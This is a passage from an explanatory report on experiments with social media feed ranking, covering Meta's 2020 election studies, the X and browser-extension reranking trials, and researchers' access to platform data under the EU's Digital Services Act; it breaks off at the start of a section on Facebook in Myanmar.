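Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to hold back false claims of voter fraud, so the comparison group in the chronological-feed experiment did not have Facebook's normal feed for much of the test. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used a separate Meta dataset to see how much this mattered in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* The share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election and stayed lower until March 2021.

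The experiment found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, or about 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the emergency measures had removed 24% of such posts throughout the test, the normal algorithm would have shown about 78 (59 ÷ 0.76), which is still fewer than 100.

On these figures, the algorithm's advantage falls from 41% to 22%. The calculation is rough, partly because the two studies define "untrustworthy" differently. The measures covered only part of the three months, which would make the correction smaller, but false claims probably surged after the vote, so the measures may have removed more than 24%. They would have had to remove about 41% to eliminate the advantage.

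The original team replied that its results had always been a comparison with the ranking in use at the time, and that its paper had warned that a different ranking might give different results. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that the team stood by its conclusions. The paper's wording supports the reply, but other researchers read the result more broadly. They include Budak and colleagues, in a review of misinformation research. Two of the review's five authors had worked on the Meta project.

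People disagree about how openly Meta handled the changes. Meta told the editor of *Science* that it had been forthcoming. Wagner said Facebook had publicly announced that it was changing its algorithm, but that the researchers had not discussed this much. A later critique, *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, says that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the measures.

The measures probably do not explain why attitudes did not change, because the two feeds still differed a great deal. But they make it hard to say which version of Facebook the results apply to. Munger argues in *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?* that such studies produce precise numbers about platforms that change too fast for anyone to repeat the test.

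### Three months after years of exposure

The volunteers had used feeds with engagement-based ranking for years before the researchers removed some of it. Removing it can only reveal its effect if that effect then fades. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) compares this with asking long-time users of a language app to stop for a week. They would still speak the language, but that would not mean the app had taught them nothing. The sceptic Amy Orben co-wrote the paper, so the argument does not come only from critics.

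Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure the effects of earlier use. They found no sign that the results depended on how long someone had been on Facebook, which is some evidence against the idea that years of exposure had already made people's views hard to change. It would be stronger evidence if the sample had included many new users. They also did not test the effect of showing people more like-minded content, because they thought that would be unethical. Adding such content might increase polarization more than removing it reduces polarization. *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which turning X's algorithm on shifted some opinions, but turning it off did not shift them back.

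The timing also made a change in polarization harder to find. Wagner thinks polarization is probably least likely to fall during an election. He says the study would ideally have begun nearly two years before the vote, with some people in the experiment early and others late.

### Your own feed and everyone else's

A longer experiment in a quieter year would still leave the largest problem. Each Facebook test changed the feeds of a tiny fraction of the site's roughly 230 million American users while the rest kept theirs. In simplified form, a person's attitude depends on both:

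outcome = (a × own feed) + (b × everyone else's feed)

Here "own feed" is 1 if the person has engagement-based ranking and 0 if not, and "everyone else's feed" is the share of other users who have it. The number a is the effect on a person of having the ranking in their own feed, and b is the system-level effect, which reaches them through what everyone else reads, writes and shares.

The ranking algorithm could still affect readers in several ways after their own feeds become chronological. A friend might share an angry post because the algorithm put it first, and the post would then appear in the reader's chronological feed. A politician might learn that insults spread further and start using them on television too. Newspapers might choose different headlines to suit the algorithm.

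As an invented example, suppose the outcome is the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties on a 100-point scale, and ranking affects it with a = 0.2 and b = 6.

| Situation | Own feed | Everyone else's feed | Points added to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 1 | 1 | 6.2 |
| Volunteer whose ranking is switched off | 0 | 1 | 6.0 |
| Ranking switched off for everybody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

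The experiment finds a difference of 0.2 points between the volunteer and the ordinary user. That difference leaves out b, which adds 6 points to both. Even the like-minded experiment would have been too small to distinguish 0.2 from zero. Yet switching the ranking off for everybody would narrow the gap by 6.2 points. Stray and colleagues report that the gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in recent decades, so this would undo roughly ten years of growth.

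Recruiting more volunteers would not help. A larger sample would measure the effect of a person's own feed (a) more precisely, but the effect of everyone else's feed (b) would still cancel out. In the like-minded experiment, about 11,700 people, or 0.005% of American users, had the altered feed, so the value for everyone else's feed effectively stayed at 1.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues illustrate the problem with a power grid. If engineers raise demand at a few substations, the grid copes, and they might conclude that high demand is harmless. If they raise it at many, the whole grid fails, including the substations they left alone, so comparing those with the substations where they raised demand again shows no difference.

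The same formula gives a reassuring answer if b is near zero, because the experiments then come close to measuring the full effect of ranking, which is tiny. b could also be negative, for instance if reshares help everyone's friends learn the news. The null results are compatible with all of these values.

### How large is the system-level effect?

Nobody has measured b for a ranking algorithm. The strongest reason to think it is large comes from studies of places that got fast internet or social media earlier than others for reasons that had little to do with politics. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a fairly consistent pattern of more hate crime, lower trust, more polarization and more support for populists in these places. Whole communities got access together, so the comparisons include both a and b.

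These studies also capture the effects of everything else that came with the technology, such as partisan websites, and they measure the effect of access rather than ranking. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that the studies' assumptions can be hard to justify. They argue that different studies rest on different assumptions, and it would be odd if all of them failed in the same direction.

The evidence that feeds change what people post is more direct. One analysis found that incivility in American politicians' tweets rose 23%, and attributed the rise partly to the approval that rude tweets received. Another example is the Polish party that blamed Facebook's 2018 ranking change for its increasingly negative posts. Milli and colleagues point out that the chronological-feed experiment could not capture such effects. But showing that posts became nastier establishes only part of b, since politicians'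 nasty posts may be no more persuasive than the other posts in the experiments.

Two findings suggest a smaller b. When whole American campuses got Facebook at once, the effect on students' mental health was modest, though this is weak evidence about politics. Polarization has also been rising since 1978, long before social media feeds existed, so most of the growth over that period must have other causes. Ranking could still have sped it up recently.

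The system-level effect is sometimes smaller than tests on individuals suggest. In experiments, people shared misleading posts less when the posts carried a warning. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a model of how posts spread that predicted X's crowd-written "community notes" would do little to reduce exposure, because popular accounts spread a post widely before a note appears. Later observations supported this prediction.

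Stray and colleagues expect that a company would reduce polarization more by changing its ranking for everybody than they did in their experiment on volunteers, partly because creators would respond to the change. That is a reasonable guess. Overall, the evidence suggests that ranking probably affects what people post, but it is unclear how much that affects what others believe.

### Designs that could measure it

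To measure b, an experiment has to change the feeds of people who influence one another. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide to field experiments, cites work on graph cluster randomization. Researchers divide a network into clusters of people who are mostly connected to each other, then randomly choose whole clusters, instead of individual people, to get the new ranking. Most of each member's friends then get it too.

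The guide also cites a way to check whether this matters, which is to run an ordinary individual-level experiment beside the clustered one. Return to the invented numbers, and suppose that 60% of the influence on each person comes from inside the cluster:

- individual-level experiment: a = 0.2
- clustered experiment: a + 0.6b = 0.2 + 3.6 = 3.8

Dividing the difference of 3.6 by 0.6 recovers b = 6. If the two experiments gave the same result, b would be close to zero. This calculation assumes the effect grows in proportion to the number of people whose feeds change. That may be false, as with the power grid, so researchers would ideally change 20% of the feeds in some clusters, 50% in others and all of them in the rest.

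Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no social media trial that has assigned whole friend networks together in this way. One obstacle is the loss of precision, because people in the same cluster influence one another and share the same local news, so thousands of them provide much less information than thousands of separate volunteers. Another is consent, because a design that needs all of someone's friends cannot rely on the 1.3% of people who accept an invitation.

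Clusters would also miss part of b, because a senator or a newspaper with a national audience will not change its tone when only a few thousand followers have a new feed. Changing the feed for a whole country or language area would capture that response, but there are few countries to compare, and an election or a recession in one of them could hide the feed's effect.

The easiest solution is for a company to take a change it already plans, introduce it in randomly chosen countries a few months before the others, and survey people in both groups. When Facebook began ranking by "meaningful social interactions" in 2018, a staggered launch could have shown whether politics became nastier sooner in the countries that switched first. Instagram's randomised tests of each new term in its formula cannot show such effects when they assign individual users, because everyone else's feed stays the same.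 A company can therefore test every change this way without measuring the combined effect of all its changes.

Outsiders have begun to gain some of this power on open platforms. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) describes how independent researchers can build and alter feeds on the social network Bluesky without the company's permission. A research group could in principle offer one feed to whole circles of friends and another to other people. But people would have to choose to use these feeds, and Bluesky's users may differ a good deal from Facebook's.

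## What have experiments run independently of the platforms found?

Researchers can test different feeds on X, Facebook and Reddit without the companies' help, even though these platforms do not let outsiders build feeds as Bluesky does. They can pay people to use a setting the site already offers, or ask them to install software that rearranges the feed before it appears on the screen. Experiments of both kinds have shifted political attitudes, unlike Meta's 2020 feed experiments.

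### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between the algorithmic "For You" tab and the chronological "Following" tab. Gauthier and colleagues recruited 4,965 active American users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the tabs and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. Three-quarters had been using "For You", the default, and the rest "Following", so the experiment turned the algorithm on for some people and off for others.

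Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved their political views to the right. An index of their views on policy and current news shifted by 0.12 standard deviations compared with people who kept the chronological feed. Turning the algorithm off had no detectable effect. The estimated shift in the same index was 0.017 standard deviations to the right, and the margin of error rules out a leftward shift of more than about 0.03. Neither switch changed affective polarization, party loyalty or life satisfaction.

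| Feed before the study | Feed during the study | Called the Trump investigations unacceptable | Did not view Ukraine's president positively | Followed a conservative account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 19.6% | 33.4% | 8.0% |
| Chronological | Algorithmic | 25.2% | 40.9% | 11.7% |
| Algorithmic | Algorithmic | 23.4% | 41.0% | 9.8% |
| Algorithmic | Chronological | 22.4% | 40.2% | 10.0% |

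Everyone below the top row had used the algorithm at some point, and their answers are similar, even though the people in the bottom row had just spent seven weeks without it. The comparison is only suggestive, because people had chosen their original feeds themselves.

The accounts people follow probably explain much of the pattern. Compared with the chronological "Following" feed, "For You" contained more posts by political activists (27% against 22%) and fewer by news organisations (11% against 27%). It also favoured conservative posts. People who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their "Following" feed too. By the end, their "Following" feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched, so switching back would not have restored their old feed.

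This would also help to explain why a 2018 experiment that paid people to leave Facebook reduced polarization, since people who left stopped seeing the accounts they followed as well as what the algorithm recommended.

No participant in the study had the algorithm turned on and then off again, so the persistence is an inference from comparing two different groups. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the result, but these users may also have differed in ways the surveys did not record, such as wanting more control, and so reacted more to the algorithm. The evidence on accounts is also limited. Only 556 of the people who began on the chronological feed shared their account names, so the rise from 8.0% to 11.7% amounts to about ten people. The effect on opinions came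 mainly from Republicans and independents, and was measured on one platform during one summer.

Whether a shift to the right is a harm depends on one's politics, but a shift to the left or towards a false belief could persist in the same way. A chronological tab would then be a poor remedy, because it stops new recommendations without undoing what the old ones led to. To undo the effect, a company would have to deal with the accounts a user already follows, perhaps by listing those found through recommendations and asking which to keep. People who make the early-correction claim tend to assume that a fix ends the failure. If the effects last, fixing the product late protects new users but does much less for existing ones.

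### Rearranging the feed in the browser

X's two tabs allow only one comparison, so to test a ranking that no company offers, researchers use a browser extension, an add-on like an ad blocker. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that used one with 1,256 American X users in the summer before the 2024 presidential election. *Science* published a revised version in 2025.

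When a participant opened "For You", X sent the browser a batch of about 35 posts. The extension intercepted the batch and sent it to the researchers' server, where a small language model picked out the political posts. A larger model, GPT-3.5, then checked each of these for eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. The server reordered the batch and sent it back, which took about three seconds when the feed first loaded. The control groups' feeds also went through the server but came back in X's original order, so the delay could not explain any difference between groups.

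Before the changes began, about one post in ten was hostile. In one experiment, the server moved hostile posts so far down that participants saw 91% fewer of them. It deleted none because, one of the researchers told Northeastern University, "there might be censorship concerns". In a parallel experiment, the server inserted extra hostile posts from the participant's own political side, which raised exposure to hostile posts by 23%.

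After a week, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate the size of each change to about three years of the national trend. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, and those who saw more reported more of both. These emotional effects did not appear in the survey at the end.

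Two separate groups moved in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, which makes a fluke less likely, but each estimate is imprecise. The gain of 2.1 degrees could plausibly be anything from 0.15 to 4.06, and the researchers measured it one day after the experiment ended. A 23% increase in hostile posts also had as large an effect as a 91% cut, which is odd. This may be because the inserted posts came from the 100 most hostile ones available, or the true effects may differ more than the estimates do.

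The result is also consistent with the finding that X's own tabs did not change affective polarization. A chronological feed still carries hostile posts from the accounts a person follows, whereas the extension singled out hostile posts.

A company that adopted this ranking would have a political problem. The classifier labelled 34% of the political posts in Republicans' feeds as hostile and 29% of those in Democrats' feeds, so demoting such posts would change Republicans' feeds somewhat more. The effect on warmth did not differ significantly by party, but that would probably not satisfy people who saw their own side's posts demoted.

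### Five rankings on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was larger and longer. Stray and colleagues held a competition for ranking ideas, chose three entries and added two rankings of their own. They randomly assigned 9,386 American adults to one of the five rankings or to the platforms' usual feeds, using a browser extension that worked on Facebook, X and Reddit. The study ran from September 2024 to February 2025, but participants had used the new rankings for only three to four months when they answered the final survey.

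Two of the rankings relied on "bridging" qualities, such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, which software scored in every post. One sorted posts by their average bridging score. The other also subtracted points for bad qualities:

score = bridging − (½ × manipulation) − (½ × toxicity)

"Manipulation" here covers fearmongering, stereotyping and appeals to outrage, and "toxicity" covers insults and threats. In an invented example, a moving personal story that ends in abuse of the other party scores 0.7 for bridging, 0.6 for manipulation and 0.5 for toxicity. A calm explanation of a new tax scores 0.6, 0.2 and 0 on the same measures. The abusive story ranks higher on bridging alone, but subtracting half of each post's manipulation and toxicity scores leaves it with 0.15 and the explanation with 0.5.

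The other three rankings brought in posts from outside the user's feed. "Challenging Stereotypes" replaced political posts with surprising ones, such as a prominent conservative praising a Democrat. "Diverse Approval" replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both parties would value. "Add News" inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets with varied political leanings.

| Ranking | Affective polarization (standard deviations) | Reported experiences (standard deviations) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) |
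|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Bridging minus toxicity | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 |

(An asterisk marks results that are significant at the 5% level. A minus sign under "Reported experiences" means worse experiences.)

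Taken together, the five rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. On the 100-point scale, the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points from roughly 40, partly because people felt less warmly towards their own party. The rankings had no significant effect on support for political violence, empathy for the other side or knowledge of the news.

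Wellbeing did not change either. This is close to an adult version of the ranking experiment that is missing for teenagers. The result gives no sign that ranking affects mood much, but adults using Facebook on laptops are weak evidence about fifteen-year-olds on Instagram.

Participants also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. The measure asked whether they had recently had a meaningful connection on each site, learned something useful, or seen something upsetting or bad for the world. The decline in experiences is statistically stronger than the fall in polarization, because it would remain significant after a strict correction for the study's roughly ten main outcomes and the fall in polarization would not. However, all five rankings moved polarization in the same direction, and the researchers had committed in advance to combining them, which supports the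 polarization result.

### What an extension misses

The extensions worked only on computers. Stray and colleagues recruited people who did at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer, but the platforms' own rankings still ordered what they saw on their phones. That probably weakened the effects. It also makes the figures for time spent less reliable, because someone who disliked the new feed could switch to a phone, and the extension would record that as a drop in use.

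A browser extension can also rearrange only the posts that the platform sends. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* points out that a site that selects posts for engagement may send only highly engaging ones, leaving researchers to choose among those. Rankings that add posts partly avoid this problem, but the added posts come from lists of sources that the researchers picked. Creators keep writing for the platform's existing ranking, so the method misses the effects of changing the ranking for everyone.

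Many participants also drop out. Of the 17,095 people who installed the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 3,739 answered the final survey. The new rankings could not have caused the first departures, because everyone kept the usual order for at least the first two weeks. The researchers suspect that people were confused about when they would be paid. People with new rankings were no more likely to skip the later surveys than people in the control group, so the comparison is fair for those who stayed. But those who stayed are an unusual group, and the results may not apply well to people who would not let a stranger's software read their feed for months.

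### The price of another objective

Stray and colleagues report that their rankings reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.20, and raised time on X by 0.32. These headline figures probably describe only the two bridging rankings, because they almost exactly match the results the paper gives for those two alone. A simple average of all five rankings is about −0.29 minutes for Facebook and +0.13 for X.

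The changes in time spent amount to seconds a day for each user, but they matter more to the company because participants spent only about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook on their computers and 3 minutes on X. A loss of 0.37 minutes is 6.5% of the Facebook total, which an advertising business would not consider small. A change with that effect would presumably have failed the test that Zuckerberg reportedly set in 2020, of causing no material loss of interactions.

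On X, the ranking that subtracted toxicity reduced polarization and increased use. People also liked, shared and otherwise interacted more, which suggests that the feed suited them at least as well, and that they weren't just scrolling longer to find what they wanted. If so, X's own ranking was not maximizing engagement, and X could have made its feed less hostile without losing any. "Diverse Approval" had the reverse pattern, with a loss of use on X and no significant change on Facebook, so these results give no general answer about how a better objective affects use.

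The 2024 version of the study by Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in likes, reposts or time on X when people saw fewer hostile posts, but this evidence is weaker than it first appears. Those people liked 4.2% of the posts they viewed, against 5.0% in the control group, and reposted 0.46%, against 0.74%. A company would care a great deal about a fall of a sixth in likes, and the study was too small to show whether the fall was real. There is some reason to expect any loss of engagement to be modest, since hostile posts attracted no more engagement than other political posts.

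The benefits are also modest. Stray and colleagues cite a review in which other methods of reducing partisan hostility moved people an average of 5.4 points on the 100-point scale, compared with 1.5 points in the extension experiment. Most of those methods were single sessions whose effects may fade, whereas a company could apply a new ranking to every user and leave it running. That is a fair argument for trying a new ranking, but an extension cannot test the full-scale effects it depends on.

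Experiments of this quality are also expensive for outside researchers. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge screened more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 on recruitment. Facebook, X and Reddit already have the users, including those on phones, so they could run the same comparison on a far larger sample.

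## Why do outside researchers lack the data to detect harms?

Experiments with volunteers can show what a different ranking would do. But researchers need records of what people saw to find out whether the existing ranking has already harmed them, and the platforms hold those records.

To find out whether Instagram's recommender deepens depression in some teenagers, a researcher needs to know which posts each teenager saw, when they saw them, and how the same teenagers fared over the next few years. To separate cause from effect, she also needs a change to the feed that affected only some of them, for reasons unrelated to their mood.

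| What the study needs | Who holds it | What outsiders use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Which posts each person saw, and in what order | The platform | People's own estimates of their hours; browser extensions, which miss phones |
| Which version of the ranking each person had | The platform | Outside events, such as Facebook's opening dates at colleges |
| How each person fared later | Doctors, schools, survey teams | The same records, with nothing to match them to |

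Allen's team, for example, knew how many views each vaccine link had received, but had to predict the effect on vaccination from laboratory experiments.

Poor records also make a harm slower to detect. If the errors in a measure are random, they shrink the correlation that researchers see:

observed correlation = true correlation × accuracy of the measure

"Accuracy" here means the correlation between a measure and the thing it stands for. As an invented example, suppose the true correlation between seeing a certain kind of post and later depression is 0.15, and teenagers' reports of their hours have a correlation of 0.4 with how many such posts they saw. If the reporting errors are random, a researcher using those reports would see a correlation of about 0.06. By the usual statistical conventions, she needs about 350 people to detect a correlation of 0.15 and about 2,200 to detect 0.06.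 But the errors may not be random. If depressed teenagers overestimate their hours, the correlation will look too large, so better data could raise or lower the estimate.

The most valuable records are probably those of the platforms' own experiments. Instagram assigns users at random whenever it tests a new term in its formula. An outsider who knew which users were in which group could compare their health afterwards, and the random assignment would show whether the new term caused any difference. Many of these tests are too short, or change too little, to affect anyone's health, and they would miss system-level effects. Researchers still asked for such data when the EU was writing its data access rules, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), notes on a lecture by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

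### How access shrank

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe an early "Wild West" in which academics copied data from sites or made private agreements with companies. The Cambridge Analytica scandal followed in 2018, when the press revealed that an academic's quiz app had collected data on tens of millions of Facebook users, most of whom had never used the app, and that the data had gone to a political consultancy.

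Facebook offered a controlled alternative called Social Science One, which gave approved academics data on the links people shared. In 2021 the company admitted that the data left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it could not determine. The missing users were probably the least political ones, so the error was not random.

That same summer, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who ran the Ad Observatory. Its volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded the political ads Facebook showed them. Facebook said the extension also collected information about people who had not agreed to take part, and that its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required it to act. The commission replied that the settlement allowed for good-faith research.

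Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following posts on its platforms (Boutopoulou 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Goanta and Iamnitchi add that X now charges high fees for access and that TikTok's research tool is "mysteriously incomplete and buggy".

Researchers mostly lost data on public posts, which suits the study of misinformation. Twitter's research service and CrowdTangle never recorded which users had seen a post. Researchers who study teenagers and depression therefore had much less useful data to begin with, which helps to explain why they have argued for a decade about hours of use.

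### Public data under the EU's law

The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU law, requires platforms to give researchers data access that they previously granted at their discretion. The duty applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. In August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026). Article 40 gives researchers access to public data under paragraph 12 and to internal data under paragraph 4.

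Researchers apply directly to the platform for public data. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and ask only for what they need to study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as harm to minors or elections. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) add that the platform must respond without undue delay and, where technically possible, supply the data in real time. Researchers whose requests fail can complain to the Commission, which looks for patterns that suggest a wider breach rather than ruling on single cases.

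The German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung noted that early applicants met enough obstacles that the Commission questioned 17 platforms. X has since rejected about three-quarters of requests, while TikTok has approved about three-quarters, according to Bruns's notes on Snurblog. Some platforms also request much more information in their application forms than Article 40 requires.

Even with a high approval rate, researchers may get poor data. In October 2025 the Commission announced preliminary findings that TikTok and Meta had broken the rule (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) reports that the Commission suspected Facebook, Instagram and TikTok of setting up burdensome procedures that often left researchers with partial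 or unreliable data. DW's *TikTok, Meta in breach of transparency obligations* (2025) notes that this could hamper research into whether children see harmful content. A preliminary finding carries no penalty, and when the Commission listed its enforcement actions in May 2026, the only fine was the one on X (*Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026).

The European Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025 for three breaches, one of which was blocking researchers' access to data. The others concerned its paid blue checkmarks and its archive of advertisements. X's terms of service forbade independent collection of public posts, and its official access procedure added further hurdles, according to Pingen in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. X then had 90 working days to fix its data access, according to IRIS Merlin's *European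 Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. On 16 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan and gave the company six months to carry it out (Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE* (2026)).

If X keeps to the plan, researchers will have proper access by mid-January 2027, two and a half years after the Commission's preliminary findings against the company in July 2024 and more than three years after Twitter ended free access. This correction came from a regulator, and it changes what outsiders can learn about the feed without changing the feed itself.

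### Vetted access to internal data

Public posts cannot show who saw what. For that, researchers need the vetted route in paragraph 4, which runs through national regulators called Digital Services Coordinators:

1. The researcher applies through an EU website, either to the coordinator in her own country or to the one where the platform has its EU base. For most of the large platforms that is Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.
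2. A home-country coordinator gives a first opinion and forwards the application. Only the coordinator in the platform's country can approve it.
3. Within 80 working days, that coordinator either sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data or tells the researcher why it will not. It can extend the deadline.
4. The platform can ask for changes, for example because the data do not exist, and can propose mediation. The coordinator has the final say on the changes.
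5. The researcher receives the data, or analyses them inside a secure system without taking a copy away.

Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven criteria. Besides meeting the conditions for public data, an applicant must first consider whether public data would be enough, belong to a research organisation, study systemic risks or the measures against them, and publish the results free of charge.

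None of this could start until the Commission had written detailed rules, known as a delegated act. It adopted them in July 2025, and they took effect on 29 October 2025, about three years after the DSA became law.

Goanta and Iamnitchi's team applied to the Irish regulator for TikTok data to study how paid promotion had amplified candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for posts, records of reshares outside the platform, reported content and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules. The regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of the seven criteria. For example, the team had not proved that its members were university researchers, because their documents were not in English or Irish.

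Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves for their application's failure. They had treated it like a bid for a research grant, when it is a legal procedure that calls for a university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff. They also applied before the regulators had published their guidance. But the team consisted of two computer scientists and a legal scholar, and two of its members had taken part in a pilot project on how Article 40 would work. Since even they failed badly, a small psychology department has little chance without help.

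By 19 May 2026 the coordinators had received 49 applications. In mid-September they had still approved none, according to Bruns, although some were going through several rounds of questions. By then the law had been in force for four years, but the vetted route had not produced a dataset. It may still be too early to call the system a failure, since the first applicants were testing a new procedure and one Irish regulator handles most of the work.

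The rules have other limits that practice will not cure:

- **Missing data.** A platform can reply that the data do not exist. A company that never measures a harm, or whose lawyers rule out the study, as Sattizahn said Meta's did, has nothing to hand over.
- **The meaning of "data".** Neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines the word. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms use the gap to offer only aggregated, anonymous and predefined datasets. Totals of that kind would hide a harm that falls on a small group.
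- **Finding out what to ask for.** Platforms should publish catalogues of their data, but the catalogues need not be complete, and Bruns reports that they are still superficial.
- **One platform at a time.** A study of teenagers who move between Instagram, TikTok and YouTube needs a separate application for each.

### The platforms' reasons

Platforms told EU officials that their data were highly sensitive and that researchers would handle them carelessly. Cambridge Analytica showed that this concern has some basis. A record of what a depressed girl watched late at night is sensitive, and it becomes much more so when linked to her medical history, as a study of harm requires.

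Researchers reply that the same platforms regularly sell such data. That is a good answer for public posts, which X will supply to anyone who pays its fees, but a weaker one for private viewing records. A better answer is that researchers can study private records without taking them away, as they did in Meta's 2020 election project. Meta set the terms of that project, whereas the coordinator sets them under Article 40. Privacy is therefore a poor reason to refuse researchers access altogether, though it is a good reason to control how they see the data.

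Goanta and Iamnitchi's rejection gives the security argument some support, since one of the criteria they failed was proving that they could keep the data safe, though their precautions had been good enough to win research grants. Universities may well need to improve their data security, but the shortcomings are fixable.

Trade secrets are a weaker objection to sharing data. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency explains that commercial considerations do not justify automatically refusing access, though they can justify stricter conditions. Researchers studying harm also need to know what people saw rather than the formula that chose it, and X has already published much of its formula.

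Platforms also complain about the cost of supplying data. In February 2026 Ofcom, Britain's regulator, ordered Meta, TikTok and X to report how many posts they had removed or restricted and how many users had been exposed to harmful content. X called it the most burdensome request it had received from any regulator and said it would cost millions of pounds. On 30 October, London's High Court rejected the companies' argument that the demands were disproportionate (The Straits Times, *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog*, 2026). A regulator can evidently get figures that a university cannot, but Ofcom asked for totals, which don't show how individual users fared afterwards.

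Companies are also wary because outsiders might find something damaging that plaintiffs could use. It is hard to know how much this matters, but privacy alone would not explain why X forbade researchers to collect even public posts.

### Other routes, and the settlement's research foundation

Britain left the EU before the DSA and has no equivalent right. A British taskforce co-chaired by Amy Orben concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). Boutopoulou, the report's lead author, explains that it recommends several routes at once. Legal protection for scraping (collecting public pages automatically) would make an existing method safer. An independent intermediary could pass on data that only platforms hold, and a 2025 act already gives the government powers to set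 up a system of access.

The taskforce also wants to make it easier for people to donate their own data. Donation suits mental health research well, because someone who agrees to share her viewing history can also agree to answer questions about her mood for years. But volunteers are not typical users. Very few of the people Facebook invited to join its 2020 experiments agreed, and teenagers in serious trouble may be among the least likely to sign up.

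In the United States, a bill on researchers' access to platform data is before the Senate again, and a lawsuit may help researchers sooner. On 26 August 2026 Meta settled with the attorneys general of most states. Scientific American's *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes* reports that the agreement, which needs a court's approval, provides for a research foundation to study teenagers' well-being online, but the article mentions no right for the foundation to use Meta's data. The settlement's independent auditor gets raw data, but *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, who expects the audit reports to stay confidential.

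Without Meta's records, the foundation could fund better surveys and trials, but it would have the same gaps in its data as everyone else. With the records, it could study the settlement's effects. Meta must by default limit under-18s to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram and block them between midnight and 6 a.m. If the limits began a few months earlier in some randomly chosen states, the foundation could compare teenagers' sleep and mood between the two groups of states. If the limits begin everywhere on the same day, it will have to guess what would have happened without them.

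Meta must also let teenagers switch to a chronological feed. Comparing those who switch with those who don't would prove little, because the two groups will differ in other ways. But Meta could show a prompt about the option to a randomly chosen half of its teenage users, and the foundation could follow both halves for a year. If many more of the prompted half switched, researchers could attribute any difference in mood between the halves to the change of feed, and they would finally have a test of whether ranking affects teenagers' mental health.

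## Why was Facebook's role in Myanmar recognised so late?

Much of the evidence in Myanmar was public, whereas researchers need platforms' private records to tell whether a feed deepens teenagers' depression. Anyone who read Burmese could see the posts attacking the Rohingya, a largely Muslim minority in the west of the country, and activists had been warning Facebook about such posts since 2013. The company did little until 2018, after the army had driven more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh.

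On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide (Amos 2026, *The Court Finally Said the Word*). The defendant was the state, so the judges did not have to decide what Facebook had done. Critics make two charges against the company, which people often confuse. The first, that it hosted hate speech and failed to remove it, is well documented. The second, that its ranking showed hateful posts to more people than would otherwise have seen them, is plausible, but nobody outside the company has measured the effect.

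### From the 2012 violence to the expulsion

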